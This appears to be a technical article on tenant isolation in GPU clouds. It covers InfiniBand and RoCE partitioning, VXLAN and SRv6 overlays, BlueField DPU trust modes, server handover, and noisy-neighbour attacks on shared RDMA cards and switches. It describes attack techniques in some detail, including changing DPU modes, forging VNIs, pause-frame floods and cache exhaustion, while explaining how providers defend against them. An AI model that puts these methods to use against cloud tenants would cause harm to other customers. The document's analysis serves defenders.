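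With these limits, the SA must still receive each packet before discarding it. NVIDIA's *MAD Limiter* describes a filter that drops excess packets earlier, at the management server's network card. It counts packets by the sender's network address and limits the total from all senders, the number from each sender, and short bursts. Oracle uses a filter of this kind, with a global limit and limits on each server's rate and bursts.

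NVIDIA's filter is off by default and requires a ConnectX-7 card. It can protect the SM, but in the version the manual describes, it does not generate events that the provider could use to identify the servers exceeding their limits.

The limits could also affect innocent tenants. If an attacker rents enough servers, each can stay below its own limit while together they use up the global one, and other customers' requests may then fail. Virtual machines on one card usually share a network address, so a filter that counts by address would apply one limit to all of them, and a single tenant could use it up. Either case would mainly affect jobs that are starting or looking up new routes. Existing connections should survive, because the SA does not handle their traffic.

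### What NVIDIA's security profiles turn on

A provider can easily miss one of so many separate settings, and some neoclouds have left management keys unset. In 2026, NVIDIA introduced three security profiles that set groups of options together, which the company says reduces the work from hours or days to minutes.

The General profile is for networks with a single tenant. The Bare Metal Cloud profile is for clouds with several, and Secured Bare Metal Cloud is a hardened version of it. NVIDIA's *Optional Configurations*, another chapter of the UFM manual, gives the contents of each. The General profile, which is the default, adds no security controls. The other two compare with Oracle's clusters as follows:

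| Protection | Bare Metal Cloud | Secured Bare Metal Cloud | Oracle's GB200 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited membership of the default partition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra checks on partition assignments | Yes | Yes | Yes, against its own records |
| M_Keys | Not included | Yes, with a seed that changes periodically | Yes, one per device, changed daily |
| SM_Key | Not included | Yes | Yes |
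| Allowed list of SMs | Not included | Yes, and UFM won't start without it | Not mentioned |
| SA_Key and limits on untrusted requests | Not included | Yes | Yes |
| Filter against floods | Not included | Yes | Yes |
| Static topology file | Not included | Not included | Yes |
| SMP firewall, locked against the host | Not included | Not included | Yes |

The middle profile protects partitions from an administrator's mistakes but does little against a hostile tenant. Its extra checks look for errors such as network cards that should share a P_Key but don't. It does not turn on the M_Key, and without one, a port accepts configuration commands from anyone who can send it an SMP. Unless the provider has separately enabled M_Keys or the SMP firewall, a tenant with root could rewrite the partition tables that the profile sets up.

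NVIDIA's announcement obscures this gap. It describes the middle profile as giving providers "a strong isolation guarantee", partly because the M_Key controls access to the ports' settings, but it lists the M_Key as a feature of the secured profile only. A cloud provider that chose the middle profile because of its name would get partitions without the key that protects them.

Even the secured profile leaves out both the defence against false GUIDs and the lock on tenants' cards. The "GUID-based access control" mentioned in the announcement is, according to the manual, the list of allowed SMs, and it doesn't check whether an ordinary server's GUID is genuine. The two protections may be missing partly because a management program cannot supply them alone. The topology file needs reliable GUIDs from outside the network, and the firewall needs a setting on every server's card.

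A provider can also follow NVIDIA's runbook and set the options by hand. The runbook's mandatory settings include separate M_Keys at protection level 2, the SM_Key, the allowed list and the enhanced trust model. It lists the static topology file as optional and omits the SMP firewall and the flood filter. Another step is to replace UFM's published default password. Anyone who reached UFM's web interface with that password could change partitions without any of the keys.

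A provider can check its configuration by having UFM generate a security report, which compares the network with the recommended settings for bare-metal clouds. According to NVIDIA's *Security Tab*, the report examines the configuration files of UFM and the SM, along with the partition assignments. It can reveal a missing M_Key, but not whether the SMP firewall is on, because that setting is on the tenants' cards. The provider therefore has to query each card before the customer receives the server, because afterwards the answer would come through an operating system that the customer controls.

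## RoCE isolation: admission, overlays and who controls the enforcement point

On InfiniBand, a customer's partition depends on an identifier that the customer's own card reports. An Ethernet provider can instead assign tenants by switch port. A bare-metal customer can forge any address in a packet but can't change the port at which it arrives, because the provider owns the switch and the cabling. Some providers, however, apply their rules in the server's network card or in a small computer attached to it, both of which are inside a machine on which the customer has root.

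### VLANs, routing tables and overlays

The VLAN is the oldest way to divide an Ethernet network. Each frame carries a 12-bit VLAN number, and switches deliver the frame only to ports in that VLAN. Either the switch or the server can add the number. If the server adds it, a tenant with root can pick any VLAN the port accepts, so a bare-metal customer's port should accept only that customer's VLANs.

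A network can have at most 4,094 VLANs, which Mahalingam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual eXtensible Local Area Network (VXLAN)*, consider too few for many clouds. A VLAN also covers only one Ethernet segment, whereas large RoCE clusters route packets between racks by IP address. A switch that routes for several tenants can keep a separate routing table for each, known as a VRF (virtual routing and forwarding instance). The provider assigns each port to one VRF, and packets from that port can go only to addresses in that VRF's table. Two tenants can use the same IP addresses without conflict.

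When a packet crosses to another switch, that switch must identify which tenant's table to use. VXLAN wraps the packet in outer headers that carry this information as a 24-bit VXLAN network identifier (VNI), which allows about 16 million separate networks. The tunnel endpoint, which adds or removes these headers, can be a switch, a network card or software on a server.

The switches also share which addresses are behind which endpoint, commonly using EVPN, an extension of the internet's routing protocol. Cisco explains that each route carries a label, the route target, which determines which endpoints import it into a tenant's table. A wrong route target could therefore add one tenant's addresses to another's table, much as a wrong P_Key assignment puts a server in the wrong partition.

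### One RoCE packet, from card to card

Juniper's *Type 5 EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Implementation* follows an RDMA write through a network of this kind. Tenant 1 has one GPU in each of four servers. Servers 1 and 2 connect to one leaf switch (the type of switch next to the servers), and servers 3 and 4 connect to another. Spine switches link the leaves. A write from server 1 to server 3 goes through these steps:

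1. Server 1's card sends an ordinary RoCE packet, addressed to the IP address of server 3's card.
2. The first leaf receives the packet on a port that belongs to tenant 1's VRF. It looks up the destination in that table and finds that the address is behind the second leaf.
3. The first leaf wraps the packet. It adds a VXLAN header with tenant 1's VNI, a UDP header, an IP header addressed to the second leaf and a new Ethernet header.
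4. A spine switch forwards the packet according to the outer IP header. It has no information about tenants.
5. The second leaf removes the wrapper, uses the VNI to select tenant 1's table, and finds the port that leads to server 3.
6. Server 3's card checks the queue pair and the memory key before it writes the data.

A write from server 1 to server 2 needs no VXLAN, because the leaf that receives the packet can deliver it directly. *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a white paper from the network automation vendor Netris, says that NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet designs connect GPUs that work together to a common leaf. Most of their traffic then stays within one tier of switches, where the routing table alone keeps tenants apart.

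If tenant 1 addresses a packet to tenant 2's card, the first leaf searches tenant 1's table in step 2, finds no route and drops the packet before it uses any bandwidth between switches. This works only if the table has no catch-all route that leads outside the tenant's network. A false source address doesn't help the attacker, because the leaf selects the table by port.

An attacker could also build a complete VXLAN packet with tenant 2's VNI and address it to the second leaf. Mahalingam and colleagues warn that attackers may inject such packets, but their specification includes no defence of its own. The receiving endpoint checks that the VNI is valid and that the destination exists, but not whether the sender was allowed to use that VNI.

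In Juniper's design, the first leaf should stop this packet too, because the packet's outer destination is a switch and tenant 1's table should contain only tenant 1's addresses. The protection fails if customers can reach the underlay, the physical network that carries the wrapped packets. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested GPU clouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, they report that a misconfigured storage network gave customers access to the underlay, but they don't report forging VXLAN packets there.

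Mahalingam and colleagues suggest several defences outside the VXLAN protocol, including filtering VXLAN traffic at switches by address and port number, and using IPsec at endpoints to authenticate and encrypt it. The switch filter limits which machines may send VXLAN packets, but it doesn't check the VNI, so it can't stop a permitted endpoint from using another tenant's VNI.

The wrapper can also hide information that RoCE needs. When a link is congested, switches mark packets so that the senders slow down. A spine switch puts its mark on the outer header, and the second leaf has to copy it to the inner packet before removing the wrapper, or the mark never reaches the receiving card. NVIDIA's *VXLAN Tunnel DSCP* documents settings for this. *Cloud scale multi-tenancy for RDMA over converged ethernet (RoCE)*, an Oracle patent (Shilimkar, Becker and Brar, 2024), describes a system that similarly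 copies a packet's priority to the outer header. The system also derives the VNI from the packet's VLAN number, so a provider using this method must prevent a customer's server from choosing the VLAN freely.

VRFs and VXLAN determine where packets may go but don't divide a switch's buffers or link bandwidth between tenants. One tenant can therefore still slow another, for example by triggering the pause frames that RoCE networks use to avoid packet loss.

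### Oracle's admission through 802.1X

A server in Oracle's RoCE clusters cannot access the back-end network until it authenticates through 802.1X, a standard for controlling access to Ethernet ports. An 802.1X port initially passes only authentication messages. A program on the server sends credentials to the switch, which relays them to an authentication server. If the authentication server accepts them, the switch opens the port.

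Oracle keeps its authentication and control systems off the back-end network. When a server authenticates, the switch port receives the configuration for the compute cluster that Oracle's control plane has assigned the server to. The network then enforces isolation without relying on software on the customer's machine.

However, the customer's machine runs the authentication program. Oracle's *Enabling GPU metrics with the OCA HPC plugin* tells administrators to check that each RDMA interface has its own copy of wpa_supplicant, a common Linux program for 802.1X. A plugin for Oracle's management agent maintains the authentication. Red Hat's *Configuring Infiniband interfaces for RoCE on Oracle OCI bare metal shapes* describes an earlier helper tool for the same job and notes that RDMA also requires the server to belong to a compute cluster. Oracle's managed Kubernetes service turns on the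 plugin automatically when a customer specifies a compute cluster.

A tenant with root can stop this program, but that only cuts off their own server. They might also copy its credentials to another machine. This would gain them little if the control plane assigns clusters by physical server or port, since the second machine would still join the cluster assigned to it. Copying the credentials would be more serious if the assignment followed them. Oracle says that the control plane makes the assignment, but does not say whether credentials work on a different port.

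The port's configuration, not 802.1X, separates admitted tenants from each other. 802.1X admission mainly keeps ports closed by default, so a newly installed or wrongly cabled server can't reach anyone. On InfiniBand, by contrast, every card starts in the default partition.

### What VXLAN costs and how Alibaba replaced it

Alibaba Cloud (2026) reported in March that VXLAN adds 50 bytes to each packet and 1 microsecond of latency, and reduces throughput by 1% when training on 1,000 GPUs. The 50 bytes consist of an Ethernet header (14 bytes), an IPv4 header (20), a UDP header (8) and the VXLAN header (8). Using IPv6 for the outer header would raise the total to 70. A RoCE packet can carry up to 4,096 bytes of data, so the extra 50 bytes make a full packet about 1.2% larger.

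The larger loss that Alibaba's engineers measured earlier on a virtual function with VXLAN may include other overhead from the virtual function. The overhead also depends on where the tunnel starts. In Juniper's design, the leaf switch adds the wrapper, so neither the link between server and switch nor traffic within one leaf carries the extra bytes.

Alibaba has replaced VXLAN in its AI clusters with a scheme based on Segment Routing over IPv6 (SRv6), which encodes forwarding instructions in IPv6 addresses. It switched partly because it needed more addresses. Connecting ten of its clusters over IPv4 would have taken 380 blocks of 65,536 addresses each.

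In the new scheme, the tenant's number is part of the address, so packets inside a data centre need no wrapper. Each server's network card receives a 64-bit prefix. A container's address consists of that prefix, a 24-bit tenant number (the same length as a VNI) and a number for the container's interface. Alibaba gives these examples of addresses for tenants 1 and 2 on the same server:

```
2001:beef::0000:0100:0000:0001   (tenant 1)
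2001:beef::0000:0200:0000:0001   (tenant 2)
```

NetPila, which runs on the server side, compares the tenant numbers in a packet's source and destination addresses and lets the packet through if they match. Both the sending and receiving servers apply this rule. Alibaba adds an outer header only on the backbone between regions, and this header lists the points that the packet must pass through. In March the system covered 90,000 servers in more than 14 clusters.

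The rule compares two packet fields that the sender writes, a limitation that the switch-based design avoids. If a tenant could forge a source address containing the victim's tenant number, the numbers would match at both ends. Isolation therefore also requires a way to stop containers from forging source addresses, as spoof checking does for a virtual function's MAC address. The provider can supply this on a server it controls, but a bare-metal customer with root could bypass any check that runs on the server's own processor.

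### Switch, card or DPU

A provider can enforce RoCE isolation in the switch, the network card or a DPU, which is a card with its own processors. They differ in what a bare-metal customer would need in order to tamper with them:

| Enforcement point | What a customer with root would need | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | A flaw in the switch, or access to its management interface | It can't tell apart tenants who share a port |
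| Network card | Control of the driver and settings, which root provides unless the provider has locked the card | It is in the customer's server, and the customer's software operates it |
| DPU that trusts the host | Root on the server | The customer can replace the DPU's software or turn off its rules |
| DPU that does not trust the host | A flaw in the DPU, or access to its management network | The provider has another computer to secure and update for every server |

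For bare metal, the switch is the safest of these, because each port has only one tenant and the customer has no normal way to change the switch's rules. The provider must reconfigure it whenever a server is reassigned to another tenant. Netris' software generates the VRF, VNI and list of switch ports from a list of the tenant's servers. Netris warns that these updates can reach a cluster's different networks at different speeds, which leaves short periods when isolation is incomplete.

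NVIDIA's *Overview* of its Infra Controller describes the opposite approach. The switches' configuration stays the same when tenants change, and a DPU in each server wraps front-end traffic in VXLAN. For back-end Ethernet, NVIDIA lists VXLAN on the ConnectX card for a future release. Providers would then not have to reprogram switches, but back-end enforcement would move into the customer's server and depend on the card's locks and firmware signatures.

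Software on the server's own processor can also act as the tunnel endpoint. Netris offers this mainly for shared machines, such as those that run Kubernetes control software. It would be a poor choice for bare-metal servers, because a customer with root access could change the VNI.

None of these enforcement points corrects every mistake. Cisco says the network cannot detect when a tenant on a shared server is given the wrong network card. The network also can't separate two jobs that belong to the same tenant, which matters when a tenant resells its servers to its customers. Cisco is developing a way to separate individual jobs but describes it as an architectural direction, not a shipping feature.

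### The modes of a BlueField DPU

NVIDIA's BlueField DPU combines a ConnectX network card with a small Arm computer that has its own memory, operating system and management port. When the Arm computer controls the card, it runs a virtual switch that can examine the first packet of each new flow. The virtual switch then loads a rule into the card's embedded switch so later packets can bypass the Arm cores. At start-up, the server has no network access until the virtual switch has loaded its rules.

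NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three modes:

| Mode | Who controls the network functions | Is the server trusted? | Default for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | The server, as with an ordinary card | Yes | SuperNICs |
| DPU mode | The Arm computer | Yes | DPUs |
| Zero-trust mode | The Arm computer | No | None |

In DPU mode, the server's administrator can update the BlueField's firmware, reset it and change its mode. This is reasonable when one company runs both the server and the DPU. On bare metal, however, the server's administrator is the customer. As Nanos and colleagues put it, NVIDIA then trusts the party that the provider is trying to isolate.

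A customer may be able to disable the provider's virtual switch without breaking into the DPU. By default, someone with root on the server can switch the DPU from DPU mode to NIC mode with one command. After a reset, a BlueField-3's Arm cores are inactive, so the virtual switch no longer runs. If the DPU was the tunnel endpoint, its switch port leads to the underlay, and the customer could try to send VXLAN packets with another tenant's VNI. An address filter would not stop these packets if the customer used the DPU's own address.

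The provider can lock the mode setting, but zero-trust mode goes further. It can stop the server from:

- making itself the owner of a port
- reading the hardware counters
- using the tracer, a diagnostic function
- using RShim, a private link to the Arm computer
- installing firmware

The provider can apply these restrictions individually, so a DPU described as "zero trust" may not have all five in force. The provider turns the mode on or off from the Arm computer or through the DPU's baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate chip for remote administration. The server can't do this.

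According to NVIDIA's manual for *mlxprivhost*, the tool that restricts the server, the restrictions take effect immediately, but closing RShim requires a power cycle. If a provider runs the command and hands over the server without a power cycle, the RShim link stays open.

For training traffic, the BlueField's location also matters. Netris places DPUs on the front-end network and uses BlueField-3 SuperNICs on the back-end Ethernet. SuperNICs ship in NIC mode, in which NVIDIA does not support zero-trust restrictions. By default, the server can switch a SuperNIC into DPU mode, which starts the Arm cores. A provider with such cards on its back-end network should lock the mode and enforce isolation in the switch.

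### The private link from server to DPU

RShim lets a server install and manage its own DPU. Its driver creates a virtual Ethernet device on the server that, according to NVIDIA's *SoC Management Interface (RShim)*, works as a direct tunnel to the DPU's operating system. NVIDIA's standard images give the DPU a fixed address on this link, and the manual publishes that address.

A strong password alone does not protect the DPU. NVIDIA's procedure for trusted servers lets the server reset the DPU's Arm cores and install a complete operating system through RShim, so an attacker could replace the DPU's operating system without logging in.

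Nanos and colleagues looked for this link from inside the environments that GPU clouds gave them. By August 2026, they had checked only a handful of providers and found RShim on at least one server. This shows that a provider has made the mistake, but not how common it is. The article doesn't report that the testers took over the DPU.

The article lists every tenant's virtual networks among the things an open RShim link exposes. On a single-customer server, though, the DPU's rules mainly restrict that customer. The greater danger to other customers is that the rest of the network may treat the DPU as a trusted endpoint. The finding also doesn't show that anyone's back-end RDMA traffic was exposed, because DPUs are usually on the front-end network.

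Nanos and colleagues cite CVE-2025-23299 as a flaw that such access would help an attacker exploit. It lets a highly privileged local user run code through a management interface of BlueField and ConnectX devices. They acknowledge that the public advisory doesn't name RShim as the affected component, so the flaw's connection to the open link is unproven. The flaw matters on bare metal even with RShim closed, because a customer with root already has high privileges on the server and the flaw also affects ordinary ConnectX cards.

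### Handing a server to the next customer

Providers commonly prepare a server for its next customer by reinstalling its operating system. This replaces the contents of the server's disk but leaves the DPU's operating system and firmware, which are stored on the DPU. If the previous customer modified them, the DPU could copy or alter the next customer's unencrypted front-end traffic as it passes through, or give the previous customer a way back in. Nanos and colleagues therefore advise providers to reinstall both the DPU's operating system and its firmware between customers.

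Ordinary network cards have a smaller version of the same problem. They have no separate operating system, but their firmware and settings are stored in flash memory and also survive reinstalling the server. A card's signature check may accept older signed firmware with a known flaw unless the card blocks downgrades.

The provider can't safely do all of this work through the server, because zero-trust mode blocks the server from managing the DPU. NVIDIA's *DOCA Platform Framework (DPF) Documentation v.25.7.1* instead describes managing the DPU through the DPU's BMC, over a separate management network. The provider also has to keep the customer off that network. NVIDIA's Infra Controller, for example, blocks access to the server's BMC from inside the server and over the network.

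A thorough handover would therefore go roughly as follows:

1. The provider removes the server from the old customer's networks.
2. It reinstalls the DPU's firmware and operating system through the BMC.
3. It starts the server from its own image, reinstalls the firmware of the other network cards and resets their stored settings.
4. It applies the zero-trust restrictions and locks the cards, then cycles the power so that RShim closes.
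5. It checks the versions and modes over the management network before it opens the switch port to the next customer.

NVIDIA's Infra Controller automates much of this. One of its design principles is "The machine is untrustworthy", whereas BlueField's default mode assumes the opposite. The controller installs the DPU's operating system and all its firmware, wipes servers and re-establishes trust in a machine when the tenant changes. NVIDIA's overview doesn't specify whether the controller reinstalls the DPU's software each time the tenant changes, so a provider relying on that would need to check.

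Routine monitoring can't replace reinstalling the DPU. According to NVIDIA's *What is NICo?*, a program on the DPU fetches its network configuration every 30 seconds and reports what it has applied. A customer who had taken over the DPU could make that program report the expected configuration while the DPU did something else.

Malicious firmware could likewise falsely report a successful update and keep running. Measured boot is one defence. Each stage of start-up records a fingerprint of the next, and the provider compares the fingerprints with known good values. NVIDIA includes measured boot and attestation of the host in the controller's security functions. Checking the host does not cover the DPU, which starts its own software. To detect tampering there, the provider needs fingerprints from the DPU itself, recorded by a component that the previous customer could not change.

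## Slowing a neighbour through shared hardware

Tenants whose packets are kept separate can still slow each other down, because they share hardware. If two tenants share a network card, one can exhaust resources on the card that bandwidth limits don't cover. If each tenant rents whole servers, they share only switches and cables, so an attacker has to congest those to slow the other tenant.

### What a bandwidth limit leaves out

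An RDMA card keeps the data it uses most in small internal memories, which Wang and colleagues put at about 2 megabytes on NVIDIA's ConnectX-6. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding RDMA Microarchitecture Resources for Performance Isolation*, describe what tenants on one card compete for:

- The connection cache holds the state of each queue pair.
- The translation and protection cache holds the addresses and access rights of registered memory.
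- The work-request cache holds requests that the card has fetched in advance and receive buffers that programs have posted.
- The processing units build and check packets and handle errors.
- The PCIe link connects the card to the server's memory.

When the card needs an entry that isn't in a cache, it fetches the entry from the server's memory, which delays the transfer. A tenant that uses many queue pairs or memory regions can push its neighbours' entries out of the cache, even if each tenant has its own virtual function (VF).

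A bandwidth limit applies to bits on the network cable, which can be a poor measure of the work inside the card. Kong and colleagues calculate the traffic from a 29-byte write, which is one byte too long to travel to the card with its request. The write takes 127 bytes on the network, including headers and spacing, but 189 bytes on PCIe: 84 to ring the doorbell, 56 to fetch the request and 49 to fetch the data. Filling a 100-gigabit network link with such writes would need 148.8 gigabits per second of PCIe bandwidth, but the PCIe link in their servers provides 128.

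They also tested the protections that card vendors offer. The victim and the attacker each had a VF and a separate traffic class, which is a hardware queue with its own share of the bandwidth. On a 100-gigabit ConnectX-5, the victim reached 80 gigabits per second alone and 50 once the limits reserved half the link for each tenant. An attacker sending 1 gigabit per second then cut the victim to 2 gigabits per second. The slides for Kong and colleagues' conference talk also include a fall from 60 to 10 gigabits per second, but as an introductory example with no card or protection specified.

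*Noisy Neighbor* found the same weakness on NVIDIA's newer BlueField-3 in 2025. Even when the attacking container was limited to 4 gigabits per second, its neighbours lost 73.4% of their normal bandwidth.

### Exhausting a shared card

The attackers in these studies use ordinary RDMA operations on their own connections. They don't need to steal a memory key or forge a packet. Kong and colleagues measured three such attacks on a ConnectX-5 without any isolation:

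| What the attacker does | What it exhausts | Victim alone | Victim under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly cancels memory registrations | Translation cache | 96.6 gigabits per second | 48.0 gigabits per second |
| Sends atomic operations, which read and change a remote value in one step | Processing units | About 60 million reads per second | About 3 million reads per second |
| Sends messages to a program that has posted no receive buffers | Processing units, through error handling | 97.07 gigabits per second | 0.018 gigabits per second |

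The first attack sends no network traffic. NVIDIA told Kong and colleagues that the card prioritised cancellations over other work. The third attack stalls the receiving card so completely that it cannot process acknowledgements, which stops the victim's traffic in both directions. On an Intel E810, the same error ended the victim's connections. A Chelsio card, which uses a different RDMA protocol built on TCP, was not affected.

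Kong and colleagues then built Husky, a test suite with 52 attacks and 20 synthetic victims. They counted isolation as broken if a victim lost more than a quarter of the bandwidth it was due. With VFs and traffic classes together, the ConnectX-5 passed one of six attack categories, error handling on reliable connections. It failed the equivalent test for unreliable connections, and the tests for caches, PCIe bandwidth and resource-intensive operations.

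These failures can slow a whole training job. Kong and colleagues ran allreduce, the operation that combines gradients, with eight workers on four servers and attackers on two of those servers. Both VFs and traffic classes were enabled. An attack on PCIe bandwidth slowed allreduce by 27.3%, an attack on the caches slowed it by almost half, and an error-handling attack stopped it. The attacker doesn't have to reach every server, because each round of allreduce can't finish until the slowest worker does.

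*Noisy Neighbor* applied similar attacks to Docker containers, each with its own VF, on two servers with BlueField-3 cards. The attacker controls one container on another machine and a decoy container on the victim's server, which it can get by starting containers repeatedly until one is placed there. When the attacker flooded the card with requests over many queue pairs, the victim's bandwidth fell from 26.61 to 1.64 gigabits per second, a loss of 93.9%, while the attacker used less than 5 gigabits per second. In another test, three victims each lost more than 90% of their bandwidth. A separate attack, which kept accessing new memory addresses, raised a victim's latency from 1.56 microseconds to 1.7 milliseconds.

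The evidence for these losses is stronger than the evidence for their cause. In a preliminary test, eight queue pairs were enough to cause the 93.9% loss. That is probably too few to overflow the connection cache, since Wang and colleagues put the number at which overflow becomes a risk on a ConnectX-6 at 50 to 100. The card may instead have taken turns among queue pairs, which favours the tenant with more of them. *Noisy Neighbor* also reports that cache misses doubled during the latency attack, but the count came from Linux's perf tool, which normally counts misses in the processor's caches, not the card's.

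All these attacks require a shared card. In 2023, Kong and colleagues knew of no cloud provider that divided an ordinary RDMA card among customers' virtual machines. To use one, customers had to rent the whole machine, so they could exhaust only their own card's resources. Providers now have reasons to share cards. Alibaba, for example, plans to run more than 100 containers on some inference servers.

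A customer who rents whole servers can still be affected indirectly. When Kong and colleagues stalled the network card of a key-value database server, clients on other machines also stopped. A training job that depends on a storage service would face the same risk if the service's servers shared their cards with hostile tenants.

### Pausing the shared cable

On Ethernet, an attacker may be able to stop a neighbour's incoming traffic without exhausting the card. A receiver whose buffers are full can send the switch a pause frame, which is a request to stop transmitting for a stated time. The switch cannot identify which tenant on the card sent the frame, so it stops transmitting to all of them.

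*Securing Self-Virtualizing Ethernet Devices* (Smolyar, Ben-Yehuda and Tsafrir, 2015) demonstrated this attack from a virtual machine with a VF, on Intel cards running at 1 and 10 gigabits per second and a 10-gigabit Broadcom card. The longest pause is the time taken to send 65,535 units of 512 bits, which is 3.36 milliseconds at 10 gigabits per second. About 300 pause frames per second, using only 155 kilobits per second, therefore stop the link completely. By the same arithmetic, stopping a 400-gigabit link would take about 12,000 frames per second, or 6 megabits per second.

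Spoof checking did not help, because the pause frames carried the attacker's real MAC address. Smolyar and colleagues built a filter, VANFC, that drops any pause frame whose sender is not the physical function. It ran on a separate Linux machine between the card and the switch and blocked the attack. That machine added 55 microseconds of delay, which they subtracted from their latency results because a filter inside the card would not add it.

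The experiment used ordinary Ethernet traffic on cards that are now old, so it doesn't show whether current RDMA cards let a tenant send pause frames. A provider should check, because many RoCE networks need pause frames.

A filter for forged pause frames would also miss those that the card itself generates. Smolyar and colleagues warned that some cards could send a pause when one guest's receive buffer filled up, and recommended leaving that function off. *Noisy Neighbor* reports a related effect on the BlueField-3. The card sent 42,535 pause frames during a test in which the attacker flooded it with write requests over 24 queue pairs. These frames signalled real congestion, so VANFC would have let them through.

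### Measuring what each tenant uses

Firmware updates have stopped some of these attacks. NVIDIA reproduced all of Kong and colleagues' findings and planned to lower the priority of memory cancellations. *Harmonic* (Lou, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that newer firmware had fixed the error-handling attack on reliable connections. Memory cancellations had little effect on the card tested, though it ran at only 25 gigabits per second. Attacks on the caches, PCIe bandwidth and processing units still worked.

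Their system, also called Harmonic, measures each tenant's use of the card and slows down those who exceed their share. It has two main parts:

- A programmable PCIe switch sits between the card and the server. A modified kernel driver tells it which memory addresses hold each tenant's queues and buffers. Whenever the card reads or writes memory, the switch looks up the address and adds the access to that tenant's total. The totals include the extra reads that follow a cache miss.
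- A rate limiter uses the congestion control that the card already has. A program on the host reads the totals every 100 microseconds. If a tenant is over its share, the program sends the tenant's connections forged congestion notifications, the packets by which a RoCE receiver tells a sender to slow down.

Harmonic limits each tenant's request rate, giving more weight to requests that use more of the hardware. An atomic operation counts as three writes, so a tenant allowed 30 million writes per second could instead send 10 million atomic operations. The modified driver also limits how many queue pairs and memory regions a tenant may have, and delays set-up commands that arrive too fast.

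Harmonic passed every Husky test that still affected a 25-gigabit ConnectX-6 Dx, and each tenant kept at least 80% of its guaranteed performance. Under attacks on the caches and PCIe bandwidth, the Redis database ran 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast with Harmonic as with VFs and traffic classes. The extra switch added less than 2 microseconds to a round trip.

The prototype's circuit board kept it from supporting faster cards. Lou and colleagues argue that the functions belong inside the card, and report that a large technology company was building parts of the design into its next card. Harmonic also needs a kernel driver that the provider controls, so it suits containers and virtual devices whose set-up commands pass through the host, but does not cover virtual machines with ordinary VFs.

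### Quotas, and how a tenant gets round them

Wang and colleagues' system, MTRDMA (2026), needs no special hardware. It replaces the library that programs use to set up RDMA. Before the replacement library creates a queue pair or registers memory for a container, it checks whether the container has reached its quota.

In tests on a 100-gigabit ConnectX-6, an attacker with 100 queue pairs cut a victim's bandwidth from 91.52 to 5.00 gigabits per second, a loss of 94.5%. With a quota on the attacker, the victim kept 91.45, a loss of 0.08%. Under Justitia and PeRF, two existing systems that divide traffic among queue pairs, the victim still lost 87% to 88% because neither system limits how many queue pairs a tenant creates. Another attacker, who registered 16,384 small memory regions, cut the victim's bandwidth from 90.40 to 21.40 gigabits per second, and a quota of 64 regions restored it to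 90.29.

The weakness is that the check runs inside the tenant's own process, where a hostile tenant can skip it. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of doing so:

| How the tenant avoids the check | What limits it | Queue pairs created |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a program without the library | A guard that refuses access to the RDMA device | 0 of 100 |
| Loads the library but calls the original functions behind it | The kernel's cap on RDMA objects | 9 of 100 |
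| Uses NVIDIA's lower-level functions | The kernel's cap | 19 of 20 |
| Sends commands directly to the kernel | The kernel's cap | 25 of 30 |

A tenant who bypasses the library avoids the separate quotas on queue pairs and memory regions. The kernel's cap still applies, but it counts all RDMA objects together. With a cap of 20 objects, an attacker could sustain only eight queue pairs. The victim lost about 30% of its bandwidth, but only because the two tenants were competing for an almost full link.

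A cap that low is impractical for many programs. The database HERD, for example, needs 1,000 memory regions but could register only 13 under a cap of 20. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a cap high enough for HERD would also let an attacker create 100 queue pairs and repeat the original attack. The 0.08% result thus holds for a tenant who uses the library, but protection against a tenant who bypasses it depends on the cap, which may have to be too high to prevent the attack.

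MTRDMA compares its records with the kernel's and detects the extra objects within about a second. It can't remove them, so the operator has to terminate the offender.

The scheme also gives a hostile tenant new ways to disrupt others, because its usage records are in memory that every tenant can write to. In four of five trials, an attacker raised a neighbour's recorded usage to its quota, which blocked the neighbour's next queue pair until the system corrected the record about a second later. A tenant can also corrupt the lock on these records, which blocks new queue pairs until the operator restarts the management program. The system can't identify the culprit, who can then repeat the attack. Existing connections continue, but a job that is starting up or replacing a failed worker has to wait.

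Even if every tenant uses the library, quotas may be hard to set. To protect tenants, the total number of queue pairs must stay below the point where the card's cache overflows, which Wang and colleagues cite as 50 to 100. They tested the system with 256 tenants and a quota of 10 queue pairs each, which would allow 2,560 in total. But that test measured how quickly and fairly the system created queue pairs, not whether it protected a victim from an attack. A single training job in which every worker connects to every other could also overflow the cache.

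Quotas also cannot prevent attacks that need few objects. Kong and colleagues' error-handling attack used a single queue pair.

### Congestion when tenants share only switches

Tenants who rent whole servers don't share network cards, but they still share the network. *MonkeyTree* (2026), which studies clusters where each job has whole servers, cites a report from Alibaba that congestion slowed up to 36.1% of jobs. These were ordinary jobs, and a hostile tenant could create congestion on purpose.

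The tenant can do this without sending a packet to anyone else. On a RoCE network that uses pause frames, it could work as follows:

1. Seven of the attacker's servers send data at full speed to an eighth, in another rack.
2. The cable to the eighth server can't carry it all, so packets fill the buffers of the leaf switch next to that server.
3. The leaf sends pause frames to the spine switches that feed it.
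4. The spine switches stop sending to the leaf. Packets for another tenant's server on the same leaf have to wait, even though the cable to that server is free.

VRFs and partitions permit this traffic because both ends belong to the same tenant. Bandwidth limits on each server might not prevent the overload either, because several servers cause it together.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) measured this pattern on 16 servers with Broadcom cards and 400-gigabit-per-second links. Seven connections sent data to one server while a victim connection crossed the same spine switches to an idle server in the same rack. With pause frames alone, the victim slowed to little more than the speed of each competing connection.

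Most RoCE networks also use congestion control to slow senders. With the common DCQCN method and one queue pair per connection, the victim still lost about 25% of its throughput. The average loss was smaller with eight queue pairs, but in some one-second intervals the victim's throughput fell 75%, to 100 gigabits per second. These results apply to whole-node rental as well as to shared cards, although the experiment used well-behaved senders.

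A hostile sender could do more harm, because congestion control relies partly on the sender's own card to slow traffic down. A bare-metal customer may be able to change the card's settings or send packets by another route. *Noisy Neighbor* also cites an attack called LoRDMA, in which several senders transmit short, coordinated bursts. The bursts trigger pause frames and cause DCQCN to slow connections that didn't cause the congestion, while the attackers' average traffic stays low.

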